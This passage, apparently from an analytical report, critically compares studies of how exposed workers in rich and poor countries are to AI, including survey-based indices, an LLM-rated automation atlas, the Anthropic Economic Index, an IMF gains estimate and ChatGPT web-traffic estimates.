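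In the real data, tasks within occupations account for 78 per cent of the variation between countries, the mix of occupations for 31 per cent, and the interaction between the two for minus 9 per cent. The researchers write that the mix of occupations explains only 22 per cent, apparently because they add the last two figures.

The first version of *Workers' exposure to AI across development*, published in March 2025, covered 103 countries and attributed about 47 per cent of the variation to task content. The October version covers 108 countries and attributes 78 per cent. Neither abstract explains the change. The five extra countries are unlikely to account for an increase of 31 percentage points, and moving the interaction from one part of the variation to another would shift the share by only 9 points. The researchers probably changed how they calculate exposure or how they divide up the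 variation. Both versions find that tasks matter a great deal, but the share changed so much in seven months that it is weak evidence that tasks matter more than occupations.

Murugan and colleagues could explain almost all the variation by the share of white-collar workers because they used a fixed score for each occupation, which excluded any differences in the tasks people do within the same occupation.

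Computer use is the strongest predictor of local exposure. In most of the researchers' models, it accounts for more of the variation between countries than education and literacy combined. About 75 per cent of American workers use a computer at work, compared with 58 per cent of Chinese workers, and this difference alone is associated with a gap in exposure of 0.10 standard deviations. Women are more exposed than men in most countries, but in the local answers they are about 0.13 standard deviations less exposed than comparable men in the same occupation group.

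### The 55 countries without a survey

Only 53 of the 108 countries have survey data. For the other 55, mostly low- and middle-income countries, Lewandowski and colleagues use regression to predict exposure, with a separate model for each of eight broad occupation groups. The 53 surveyed countries provide 70 observations because 17 of them have data from two periods. Every model includes GDP per person, and some add variables such as internet use, university enrolment or the share of people living in towns.

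Countries with predicted values help bring the study's coverage to about 89 per cent of global employment, but they add little evidence about poor countries. As with the ILO's modelled employment figures, any link with GDP partly results from how the models were built. The models also adjust older survey results using the change between the 2010s and 2022–2023. Almost all the countries surveyed in the later period are rich, so the adjustment assumes that work in poorer countries has changed at a similar pace.

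### Detailed occupation codes and access to electricity

*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) uses the original answers of about 3 million workers to labour-force surveys, rather than predictions for any country. The surveys were conducted between 2014 and 2023 in 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. They classify occupations at the four-digit level, so a seller of cooked food no longer receives the same exposure score as a call-centre salesperson.

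The scores come from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Dancers score 0, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100. The average worker scores 62 in the United States, 49 in upper-middle-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries and 37 in low-income countries. The scores are relative, so an occupation that scores 0 may still have some exposure, and a score of 37 does not mean that AI could do 37 per cent of a job. Workers with high exposure make up 12 per cent of the workforce in low-income countries and 15 per cent in lower-middle-income countries.

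These figures include no adjustment for local tasks. Demombynes and colleagues acknowledge that an occupation probably involves more sophisticated work in the United States than in a developing country, so American scores tend to overstate exposure there. They argue that detailed occupation codes reduce the problem. The codes do keep very different jobs from sharing a score, but a village pharmacist in a developing country still gets the same score as a pharmacist in Ohio.

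They also checked whether exposed workers have electricity at home. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have it, and 27 per cent use the internet. Lack of electricity reduces effective exposure mainly among rural people in those countries.

### Who is online

Gmyrek and colleagues ask which exposed workers have internet access. They start with the 2025 ILO–NASK index, which uses Polish tasks and has four gradients of exposure. They report individual survey data for 50 countries, but their appendix lists 49, of which only 26 have four-digit occupation codes. The data for the United States, Britain and Italy include only the first digit.

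The researchers extend the estimates to 135 countries. If a country has no detailed occupation codes, an algorithm finds one that does and is similar in region, population, income, internet use and occupations. The researchers then use that country's average scores for each broad occupation. On this basis, about 32 per cent of workers in high-income countries are exposed, and about 15 per cent in low-income ones. The ILO had put the low-income figure at 11 per cent a year earlier using the same index, so the difference must come from the choice of countries and employment data.

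Data on workers' internet access exist for 32 countries. For another 18, the researchers predicted access from each worker's age, sex, education and job, and from national figures such as GDP and electricity coverage. Where they could compare the predictions with workers' actual answers, 83 per cent of the predictions were correct.

Adjusting for internet access greatly reduces measured exposure in some countries. In Mali, 12 per cent of workers have exposed jobs, but only a tenth of them are online, so 1.2 per cent of the workforce is both exposed and connected. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers are exposed and all of them are online. Shop assistants make up 6.7 per cent of workers in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau, so the two countries look similar in a fixed index. But nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, compared with 4.3 per cent of those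 in Guinea-Bissau.

The surveyed countries have 441.8 million jobs in the lower two gradients, which are associated with augmentation and include shop assistants and drivers. In 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15.1 per cent, the workers are offline. That average includes rich countries, where hardly anyone is offline, so the share in poorer countries must be higher.

Workers whose jobs AI could automate are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries they make up less than 3 per cent of the workforce and are mostly graduates and office staff. Among graduates in these countries, 13.2 per cent have jobs in the upper two exposure gradients, and 72 per cent of those workers are already online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may lose jobs to AI before they benefit from it.

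They measure personal access, though. The Latin American and West African surveys record whether a household has internet access, and PIAAC records whether a person uses digital devices outside work. This is a reasonable test for a trader who might ask a chatbot about prices, but automation depends on the employer's connection. A clerk with no internet at home can lose a job to software in the office, and a translator can lose one because a client abroad has switched to AI. The finding that 72 per cent of exposed graduates are online is therefore weak evidence of how quickly firms could replace them, and the other 28 per cent are not necessarily safe.

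### Computer use as a substitute for tasks

Gmyrek and colleagues also adjust exposure for local tasks, using data from 31 countries in PIAAC and 15 in STEP. They describe each occupation in each country by how much computer use, physical work, analysis and contact with people it involves. They then estimate how exposure depends on these four features across all the countries, and use the result to rescore each occupation in each country. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall sharply in the new ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise.

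The researchers predicted STEP workers' tasks from their computer use alone, because so many STEP answers about analysis, physical work and contact with people were missing or hard to compare. The computer questions are identical in both surveys, and nearly everyone answered them. The researchers used PIAAC to estimate how computer use is related to each kind of task, then applied those estimates to STEP workers.

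The finding that workers in the 15 STEP countries do less analysis therefore largely reflects their lower computer use. A market trader who works out credit, stock and prices mentally would count as doing little analytical work. In earlier research, Julieta Caunedo and colleagues found that predicted task measures correlate strongly with measures built from the raw STEP answers, which is somewhat reassuring. The method could still miss mentally demanding work that people do without a computer, which may be common in small informal businesses.

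In the data from mostly developing countries, computer use drops and physical work increases in the highest exposure gradient, which includes many clerical jobs. This fits the example of the undeclared clerk who spends much of the day carrying documents. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that handling documents and organising events may explain the result. If so, the occupations that the index rates as easiest to automate involve more work that software cannot do in these countries.

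### Where 4.5, 14.2 and 16.2 per cent come from

When it announced its *World Development Report* in August, the World Bank (2026) reported that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. It could also meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income ones.

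*Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper by Gmyrek and colleagues, who supplied the data directly, as the source of the report's exposure data. One file contains employment by four-digit occupation, split between high-income and other countries, as in the headline figures. The licence prohibits the World Bank from sharing the data, so outsiders cannot easily recalculate the results.

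The figures closely match the ILO paper's unadjusted estimates. Jobs at risk correspond to the upper two gradients, and jobs that could gain correspond to the lower two. For high-income countries, the two shares, 14.2 and 18.7 per cent, add up to 32.9 per cent, while the paper's estimate of total exposure is about 32 per cent.

The World Bank's figures almost certainly don't adjust for local tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted the average scores but left every occupation in its original gradient, and the headline figures depend on the gradients. The figures probably don't adjust for internet access either. Before accounting for access, Gmyrek and colleagues found that about 17 per cent of jobs worldwide are in the lower two gradients, and any average of 16.2 and 18.7 per cent is close to that. If the 16.2 per cent already excluded offline workers, the unadjusted world figure would have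 to be higher.

The 16.2 per cent is therefore better understood as the share of jobs that could gain if their workers were online and did the tasks on the Polish list. Removing 15.1 per cent of these jobs, the offline share across all the surveyed countries, would reduce the figure to 13.8 per cent. The true reduction should be larger, since most offline workers live in poorer countries. The ILO paper's list of countries also omits China, so the paper's data cover only 31 per cent of employment in the upper-middle-income group. The World Bank's figures for developing countries may also leave out China, which has the largest workforce among them.

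### A language model rates 18,797 tasks in 124 economies

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, estimate exposure without a survey. They gave one of Google's Gemini models a short description of a task from O*NET and the name of a country, and asked how far current technology could take over the task in an ordinary workplace there. Repeating this for 18,797 tasks in 124 economies produced 2.3 million ratings.

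The model rated each task from 0 to 3. At level 1, technology may help but does not noticeably reduce human work. At level 2, it could take over a meaningful part of the task, and at level 3, a large part. Only tasks at levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. The model also classified whether technology would mainly replace workers, mainly assist them, or could do either.

Local conditions changed many of the ratings. In low-income economies, 43.2 per cent of all task-country pairs were exposed under the US rating but not the local one, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income economies. The typical low-income country's ranking of occupations by exposure had a correlation of 0.76 with the American ranking, compared with 0.95 for the typical high-income country.

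In the Atlas, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. The other studies report shares of workers, but the Atlas applies the same American list of tasks to every country and counts each task equally, whether millions of people do it or nobody does. It also covers ordinary software that follows fixed rules, such as payroll programs. This software accounts for over half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries. AI is essential to about 35 per cent of exposed tasks in the poorest countries, compared with more than 70 per cent in the richest.

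### Can a model know how people work in Burkina Faso?

The model was given no survey results, wages or photographs of workplaces, so its answers could draw only on its training data. People have written far more about how American firms handle invoices than about how a grain trader in South Sudan does. Where the training data is sparse, the model's answers may simply reflect a general assumption that poor countries have little automation.

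Garg and colleagues tested the local ratings against the World Bank's Firm Adoption of Technology survey, which records whether firms do common jobs by hand, with standard software or with more advanced equipment. They had usable data for 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya. For each country, they fitted a statistical model to data from the other 11 and used it to predict the technology that firms in that country used. The typical error was 12.6 per cent smaller with the local ratings than with fixed industry scores, and the local ratings gave better predictions in 11 of the 12 countries.

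The improvement came from broad differences between countries. After the researchers removed the average for each country, industry and type of business activity, the ratings explained less than 0.1 per cent of the remaining variation. The model's ratings reflected the fact that Korean firms use more advanced technology than firms in Burkina Faso, but provided no measurable information about which industries in Burkina Faso are unusually advanced or backward.

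Even the first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fixed scores contained no information about the country. Adding each country's GDP per person to them might have reduced the error by a similar amount. A second test included a measure of how ready each country was for AI, and the local ratings still improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. But all the countries were European, and the ratings again could not show which industries stood out within a country.

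In 75.1 per cent of the cases checked, a different AI model agreed with the original about whether a task was exposed. Garg and colleagues consider the broad patterns more reliable than individual ratings, and warn that the American list cannot capture much informal or locally organised work. Surveys of firms cannot fill that gap because they omit most such work. The checks support using the Atlas for broad comparisons between rich and poor countries, but not for deciding which Ethiopian clerks or traders are at risk.

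### Informality and replacement

Garg and colleagues also compare their ratings with official informality rates in 92 countries. Countries with more informal work have a smaller share of exposed tasks, but technology would mainly replace workers in a larger share of those tasks. The second relationship reverses when they control for GDP per person.

Four invented countries show how this can happen. In the two rich ones, with informality rates of 30 and 40 per cent, technology would mainly replace workers in 40 and 35 per cent of exposed tasks, respectively. In the two poor ones, with informality rates of 80 and 90 per cent, those shares are 60 and 55 per cent. Higher informality goes with a larger replacement share across all four countries, but within each pair the more informal country has the smaller share.

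Garg and colleagues suggest that making jobs formal could encourage automation, because it raises the cost of labour and because registered firms keep the records that software needs. They present this as a hypothesis, and the supporting data are limited. The model was given no information about informality, so the comparison relates official statistics to the model's estimates for whole countries. It does not compare formal and informal workers within any country.

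### Whether exposed work leans to automation or augmentation

All four studies find less exposure in poorer countries, but they measure it so differently that their figures cannot be averaged.

| | Lewandowski and colleagues | Demombynes and colleagues | Gmyrek and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 53 surveyed, 55 predicted | 25 surveyed | 135, about 50 with individual data | 124, rated by a language model |
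| Local adjustment | tasks | electricity | internet access; tasks in a separate step | tasks rated country by country |
| Result for poorer countries | 0.8 standard deviations below the US | average score of 37, against 62 in the US | 15% of jobs exposed in low-income countries | 43.2% of task ratings lose their exposed status |
| Automation or augmentation | not separated | not separated | mostly augmentation | more automation than augmentation |

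The studies disagree most in the last row. The World Bank, using data from Gmyrek and colleagues, estimates that 22 per cent of exposed jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 43 per cent in high-income countries. Garg and colleagues find the opposite pattern. In every country, they find more tasks that technology could only replace than tasks it could only assist, and the gap is widest in poorer countries. Both teams agree that technology could take over less work in total in poor countries.

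This may be partly because the Atlas includes ordinary software, which is good at replacing routine work. But Garg and colleagues find that tasks where AI is essential also lean towards replacement in low- and middle-income countries, so the inclusion of ordinary software cannot be the full explanation.

The two teams also differ in whether they count jobs or tasks. Suppose AI could fully take over a shop assistant's stock list but could not serve customers or fill shelves. Gmyrek and colleagues would count the whole job as open to augmentation, because the shop still needs the assistant, while Garg and colleagues would count the stock list as a task that technology can replace. Both descriptions are correct, and many shop assistants and drivers in poorer countries have jobs that fit both.

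Their definitions of help differ as well. In the Atlas, a task is open to augmentation only if technology would reduce the human work it requires. If a chatbot helps a nurse give better advice in the same amount of time, the task is rated at level 1 and does not count as exposed. Across all countries, 24.1 per cent of ratings are at level 1, 3.8 per cent are for exposed tasks where technology would mainly assist workers, and 15.3 per cent are for tasks where it would mainly replace them. Counting level 1 as help would raise the share for assistance to 27.9 per cent, more than the share for replacement.

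Accounting for local tasks could shift the ILO result in either direction, because it would lower both the share of jobs at risk and the share that could gain. Clerks who spend their days carrying paper are harder to replace than their index scores suggest, and shop assistants who keep no digital records are harder to help. Nobody can tell which share would fall further until someone sorts occupations into new gradients using local tasks.

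## The Anthropic Economic Index: usage data from one company

Researchers studying what people do with AI, rather than what it could do, depend largely on AI companies, which hold the records of their users' conversations. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published statistics from its records since 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. It added country figures in September 2025, and economists now use them to compare adoption in rich and poor economies.

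Outsiders can download the totals but cannot check them against the conversations. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use. The paper describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, although Anthropic still collected the data.

### From a conversation to a country total

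For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled one million conversations that free and paying users had on Claude.ai, its consumer service, between 13 and 20 November 2025. Anthropic removed conversations it had flagged as possible abuse and located the others by IP address. It excluded traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

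A Claude model then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET. If someone in Accra asks for help with a faulty program, the conversation counts towards a programmer's task, whether they are a programmer, a student or a shop owner building a website. The model also classified each conversation as work, coursework or personal use, and estimated how long the task would take a person without AI.

To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds any figure based on fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. For geographic comparisons, Anthropic's *Data Documentation* sets higher minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country.

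Companies that build Claude into their own software use a separate channel, the API, for which Anthropic publishes only worldwide figures. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the API is also separate from the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google offer through their cloud services. If a Kenyan company ran a text-message adviser for farmers on Claude, the farmers' questions would not count toward Kenya's total. The country figures therefore understate use everywhere, and outsiders cannot tell whether they miss more use in poor countries or in rich ones.

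The newest release came out in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations continuously and publishes monthly totals instead of one-week snapshots. The June report does not rank countries, so most published country comparisons still use the samples from August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026.

### The usage index and India's score

Big countries produce more conversations simply because they have more people. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, therefore introduced a usage index that adjusts for population:

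usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country's score is its share of use divided by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64), so a score of 1 means average use. In August 2025 Israel scored 7.00, the United States 3.62, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20. A country with India's score and 18 per cent of the working-age population would account for about 4.9 per cent of use (0.27 × 18).

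India has about 19 per cent of the world's working-age population but produced 7.2 per cent of Claude use that month. Dividing 7.2 by India's index value of 0.27 gives a population share of about 27 per cent, so the index must use a smaller total than the world's roughly 5.3 billion people of working age. India's roughly 990 million would be 27 per cent of 3.7 billion, and the American figures imply nearly the same total. The index therefore seems to leave out about 30 per cent of the world's working-age population, mostly in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

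Including the missing people would raise India's score to about 0.39 and the United States' to about 5.2, without changing the ranking. A score of 1 means average use among the people counted, so readers who mistake it for the world average will underestimate every country's use of Claude relative to the world average.

India's share of use fell to 5.8 per cent in November 2025, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. If its share of population was unchanged, its score would be about 0.22. Indians may not have used Claude less, because each sample contains about a million conversations regardless of total use, and a country's share falls whenever use grows faster elsewhere.

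### Countries without a figure

China, where Anthropic does not operate, is the largest country missing from Appel and colleagues' chart of income and Claude use in 114 countries. It has about 17 per cent of the world's people and a fifth of its workers. Russia, Iran, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Myanmar are also missing. All the missing countries together probably have more than a quarter of world employment. Many of their workers use other AI systems, so a country's absence from the chart is not evidence of low AI adoption.

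Smaller gaps have other causes. Western Sahara and French Guiana have no score because the World Bank's population series does not cover them. Anthropic dropped the Seychelles from its November analysis because much of the traffic from there was abusive.

The IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) reports how many conversations and countries remained at each stage of the February 2026 sample.

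| Stage | Conversations | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1,000,000 | |
| Located in a country | 805,387 | 176 |
| In countries with enough conversations for a task breakdown | 801,151 | 117 |
| In countries that also have ILO employment and wage data | | 86 |

Nearly a fifth of the conversations have no country recorded. Many probably came through VPNs, and some of their users may live in countries where Claude is unavailable.

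The next step removes 59 countries but only 4,236 conversations, an average of 72 per country. This barely changes world totals, but it leaves researchers with no task data for a third of the located countries. These countries are mostly small and together probably have less than 4 per cent of the world's population.

The 200-conversation minimum is more likely to exclude poor countries than rich ones. In a sample of one million, 200 conversations are 0.02 per cent of use. A country with a score of 2 needs about 370,000 working-age people to reach that share, while a country with a score of 0.05 needs about 15 million. Malta passed in August 2025 with 283 conversations, but Malawi and Niger, each with more than 20 million people, do not appear in the income chart. The poor countries that do appear have large populations or unusually high use for their size. This probably makes the gap between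 rich and poor countries look somewhat smaller than it is.

### What the country scores leave out about users

The index counts conversations, so it cannot distinguish a few heavy users from many light ones. Among 1,000 working-age people, ten programmers who each have 20 conversations a week produce the same score as 200 people who each have one.

Programmers probably account for much of Claude's use in India. Software tasks made up over half of Indian conversations in August 2025, compared with 36 per cent worldwide. If the Indian share was exactly half, India's score was a little under 0.4 for software tasks and about 0.2 for everything else. The score for everything else better indicates how much people outside India's large software industry use Claude, though it still includes students and office staff at software firms.

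Work accounted for only 46 per cent of Claude.ai conversations worldwide in November 2025, coursework for 19 per cent and personal use for 35 per cent. Anthropic finds that coursework makes up a larger share in poorer countries, and the largest in Indonesia. If Indonesia's score rises because more students use Claude for homework, the increase is weak evidence about jobs or output there today.

Anthropic's June 2026 report includes a survey of about 9,700 users, linked to records of how they use Claude. Only 12 per cent were women. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. The survey left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period studied, so it misses occasional users, such as a market trader who asks one question about prices.

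Respondents in high-income countries put the share of their work tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere did. Exposure studies find the opposite, but both can be true, because regular Claude users in a poor country are a small minority and probably do more of their work on computers than most workers around them. Their answers therefore don't measure how much of an average Ghanaian clerk's work AI could do.

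People in countries with low Claude use also delegate whole tasks more often, even after Appel and colleagues account for differences in the mix of tasks. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' finding that technology would mainly replace workers in poorer countries. But Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user gives an instruction and accepts the result with little discussion, so a student's request for a finished essay counts even though no worker has lost a task.

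None of the published categories covers contracts, social insurance or business registration, so an undeclared clerk and a registered clerk who both draft letters with Claude produce identical records. The index therefore gives no estimate of AI use among informal workers, even in countries with thousands of sampled conversations.

### Income and Claude use

In its January 2026 report, Anthropic states that GDP per person explains much of the uneven use of Claude worldwide. When GDP per person is 1 per cent higher, use per person is about 0.7 per cent higher, so a country twice as rich as another uses Claude about 60 per cent more per person. Appel and colleagues had found nearly the same figure, 0.69 per cent, in the August data, where income accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in use between countries.

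The slope is a correlation, and Anthropic warns that income may be a proxy for other conditions. Richer countries also have better internet access, more office work and more people who can pay for a subscription. The relationship also covers only Claude, so a country where most people prefer ChatGPT can show low use even if its people use AI heavily.

Ilan Strauss, a researcher at the AI Disclosures Project, objected that one slope cannot describe every country. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026), Strauss divided the 114 countries in the August data into three equal groups by income and estimated a slope for each. A second version of the analysis adds the November data. The brackets in the table contain standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance error.

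| Group | Slope, August | Variation explained, August | Slope, November | Variation explained, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 0.76 (0.19) | 30% | 0.85 (0.18) | 37% |
| Middle third | 0.44 (0.18) | 14% | 0.44 (0.16) | 17% |
| Richest third | 0.63 (0.20) | 21% | 0.67 (0.16) | 33% |
| All countries | 0.69 (0.04) | 71% | 0.71 (0.06) | 56% |

The November figures for the middle third exclude the Seychelles. Strauss also recalculated the uncertainty around the worldwide slope using partial pooling, which gives each of the three groups its own slope but pulls the slopes towards a shared average. This widened the likely range from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74.

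Strauss concludes from these results that middle-income countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand already adopt AI more than their wealth predicts. They could therefore raise adoption further through education, infrastructure and language skills without waiting to grow richer.

### Does the middle third behave differently?

The evidence for separate slopes is weaker than it looks in the table. In August, the slopes of the poorest and middle thirds differ by 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.26, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The middle slope could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, a range that includes Anthropic's 0.69. Strauss's wider range for the worldwide slope also includes 0.69.

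Income also explains less within each third partly because incomes vary less there. In the middle third, GDP per working-age person ranges about fourfold, from $9,273 in South Africa to $38,209 in Poland. Across all 114 countries, from Madagascar to Luxembourg, it varies more than a hundredfold. Even if the slope were the same everywhere, income would account for much less of the variation within the middle third, because language, industry and chance would matter as much there as across all countries.

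A flatter slope also does not show that a group uses more AI than its income predicts. Suppose the worldwide line predicts scores of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 for three countries, and their actual scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their slope is half as steep, yet all three countries score below their predictions. To support the claim, Strauss would need to show that middle-income countries consistently score above the worldwide line. In a later post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Strauss notes that the deviations changed direction between August and November, which makes a lasting surplus unlikely.

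The middle third also poorly matches what most people mean by middle-income countries. It includes Poland, Chile and Romania, which the World Bank classes as high-income. India and Indonesia, which it classes as middle-income, are in the poorest third, as are Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh. China is not in any of the three groups. The most populous middle-income countries are therefore outside the middle third, although Strauss justifies the focus on that group by saying that much of the world's population lives there. In the poorest third, the link with income is at least as strong as in the world as a whole.

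Including the Seychelles raises the middle third's November slope from 0.44 to 0.73. Each country counts equally in this regression, so a country of just over 100,000 people can change the result for a group that includes Brazil. Strauss criticises Anthropic for including the Seychelles, but Anthropic states in its January report that it excluded the country from all geographic analyses.

The later post makes a more modest and better supported case. It says income explains only about 17 per cent of the variation in Claude use within the middle third, and some of the rest may reflect a preference for ChatGPT. It also rejects a *Financial Times* headline about deepening inequality, because the Anthropic report did not estimate how AI use affects national productivity or growth.

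Strauss also compares the two releases to see whether the gaps are growing. Between August and November, the median increase in use was 26 per cent in the richest third, 14 per cent in the middle and 22 per cent in the poorest. These are relative gains within samples of almost the same size, so they cannot all come from higher total use. There must also have been losses elsewhere, such as India's, or a change in how many conversations Anthropic could locate. Anthropic found no sign that the worldwide gap had widened or narrowed in that period.

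### Claude use and work that AI agents could do

Income may predict Claude use partly because richer countries have more work that suits AI. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tested this with their Agent Delegability Index, which estimates the share of task time that people could hand at least partly to an AI agent. Before analysing the data, they registered a prediction that middle-income countries would use AI less than expected from their delegable work.

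Across 101 countries, the share of work that could be delegated to AI and Anthropic's measure of use have a correlation of 0.86. The gap between the two is not significantly wider in middle-income countries than in high-income ones (p = 0.270, so a difference of the observed size would often arise by chance). The comparison uses the World Bank's income groups, which classify Poland and Chile as high-income and India and Indonesia as middle-income. These groups make the test better suited than Strauss's to checking whether middle-income countries lag.

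The comparison still doesn't show that a given amount of delegable work produces the same amount of Claude use everywhere. The researchers standardised both measures, so they compared how far each country lies from the average on each one. In absolute terms, the delegable share in lower-middle-income countries is more than half that in high-income countries, but India's use of Claude per working-age person is only about a thirteenth of America's. A country can therefore have no standardised gap and still use Claude far less than a richer one does for each hour of work that an agent could do.

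The correlation of 0.86 also cannot separate the effect of the kind of work people do from the effect of income, because both measures rise with GDP. The test relies on Anthropic's usage figures, so it also leaves out the countries missing from that data and undercounts AI use where people prefer other chatbots. Middle-income countries show no detectable lag in Claude use, given the kind of work they do, but whether they lag in AI use overall is still unknown.

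### From Claude conversations to the IMF's $2.7 trillion

Fan and Nguyen use the index to estimate how much labour AI saves and which occupations benefit. They combine Anthropic's figures with ILO data on employment and wages, which for many countries distinguish only nine broad occupation groups, so they merge the 22 American groups in Anthropic's data into those nine. A street food seller and a supermarket cashier again fall into the same group, and the ILO figures do not separate formal from informal workers within it.

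The two classifications also differ on how they group technicians. The American system places IT support staff, drafters and laboratory technicians in wider professional groups, so after the conversion all their AI use counts as use by professionals. Technicians, who make up about 17 per cent of employment, therefore appear to use no AI.

To value the savings, the researchers multiply the hours saved per conversation by local wages, then scale up the result using assumptions about Claude's market share. Claude estimates the hours. It estimates, for example, that correcting existing software would take 3.54 hours without AI and 17.8 minutes with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. The total for 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of their combined GDP. Other scaling assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The researchers describe the figure as the labour cost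 of the time saved and do not treat it as an estimate of extra GDP.

Some of that time may not be working time. In the February sample, 929,714 of the million conversations match an occupational task, although Anthropic had classified fewer than half of the November conversations as work. One of the paper's examples is help with coursework, which saves an estimated 2.52 hours and counts as education work. If the calculation values a student's homework time at a teacher's wage, it overstates the labour that AI saves. The error would be largest in poorer countries, where coursework makes up a larger share of use.

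The paper's second measure, the AI concentration index, ranks occupations by pay and compares their shares of AI use and employment. The index is 0 if each occupation's share of AI use matches its share of employment, and approaches 1 if a tiny, highly paid group accounts for all the use. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fan and Nguyen conclude that almost all the gains in developing economies arise among a small group of professionals.

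Much of this difference could come from the mix of occupations. In the standard version of such an index, if all AI use belongs to the best-paid group, the score is 1 minus that group's share of employment. A country where professionals are 2 per cent of workers would score 0.98, and one where they are 25 per cent would score 0.75, even if people in both countries had the same conversations with AI. The missing technicians, by contrast, probably inflate the score most in rich countries, which employ more of them, and so make the gap with Tanzania look smaller.

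The data record the occupation that usually does a task in the United States, so they do not show that the people using Claude in Tanzania are professionals. If a Tanzanian shopkeeper asks Claude to build a website, the index assigns the gain to professionals. This could make use look more concentrated than it is, especially where small-business owners do many different jobs themselves.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, concentration scores fell in 53 of 110 countries, and the researchers find that they fell more slowly where English is not an official language. They caution that some of the decline may come from changes in Claude's customers rather than a wider spread of AI. Claude's early users included an unusually large number of software engineers, so the scores would fall as other people joined, even if AI use in the whole economy stayed the same.

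Wage data are also a problem for countries with many informal workers. The ILO's earnings series cover employees, but most Tanzanian farmers and traders work for themselves, so their place in the pay ranking depends on the earnings of the minority in the same broad group who are employees. In an extended estimate for 115 countries, Fan and Nguyen fill gaps in employment or wage data with figures from a similar country. For 29 of those countries, the estimate combines local Claude conversations with at least some employment or wage data from another country.

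## Counting ChatGPT users from web traffic and device data

ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In April 2025 its website had 46 times as many visits as Claude's, so its users give a broader picture of who has taken up AI. OpenAI ranks countries by how much they use ChatGPT but does not publish how many users each has. World Bank economists estimate those numbers from website traffic, while Microsoft estimates the use of chatbots in general from activity on Windows computers. Both methods show more use in richer countries, but their estimates of the gap differ greatly.

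### From website visits to user shares

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, by World Bank economists Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), uses traffic estimates from Semrush, a web analytics company. Semrush combines browsing records from large panels of people with tracking code on websites and data from servers. Its models use these to estimate each site's monthly visits and unique visitors, and it assigns visitors to countries by IP address. For each income group of countries, the paper then divides the number of ChatGPT visitors by the number of internet users.

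| Income group, April 2025 | ChatGPT users as a share of internet users | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user | Monthly visits per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24.3% | 8.0 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Low | 0.7% | 12.4 | 0.08 |

The share of internet users on ChatGPT is 36 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. The gap in visits is smaller, about 24-fold, because users in low-income countries visit more often. Yet the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an online atlas page that cites the same study, gives a 50-fold gap in visits for May 2025, as do Prinsloo and Stacy. Use cannot have changed that much in a month. Semrush sometimes revises its past estimates, and the atlas may average countries differently, but neither source explains the discrepancy. Outsiders cannot check because the World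 Bank has no licence to release the Semrush data.

The study's data, which end in May 2025, show middle-income countries' share of ChatGPT traffic falling after early growth. These countries produced half of the traffic within six months of ChatGPT's launch, according to the World Bank, but only about 43 per cent in April 2025.

### What website traffic gets wrong

Traffic data record browsers and internet addresses, so Semrush has to infer how many people are behind them. Someone who opens ChatGPT on an office computer, a laptop and a phone can look like three visitors, while many customers of a mobile operator often share one address. People in rich countries own more devices, so counting the same person more than once probably makes the gap between rich and poorer countries look too wide. Semrush's figures imply that 75 per cent of Singapore's internet users used ChatGPT in April 2025,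 while Microsoft estimated that 59 per cent of working-age Singaporeans used any AI tool.

Shared phones also widen the measured gap. If three siblings use one phone, Semrush may count them as one heavy user, and users in low-income countries do appear to visit unusually often. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these users ask questions for other people, but also think that early users there are keener and have fewer alternatives, such as tutors. If sharing explained all the extra visits, the true usage rate in low-income countries would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent, and the gap would be 23-fold.

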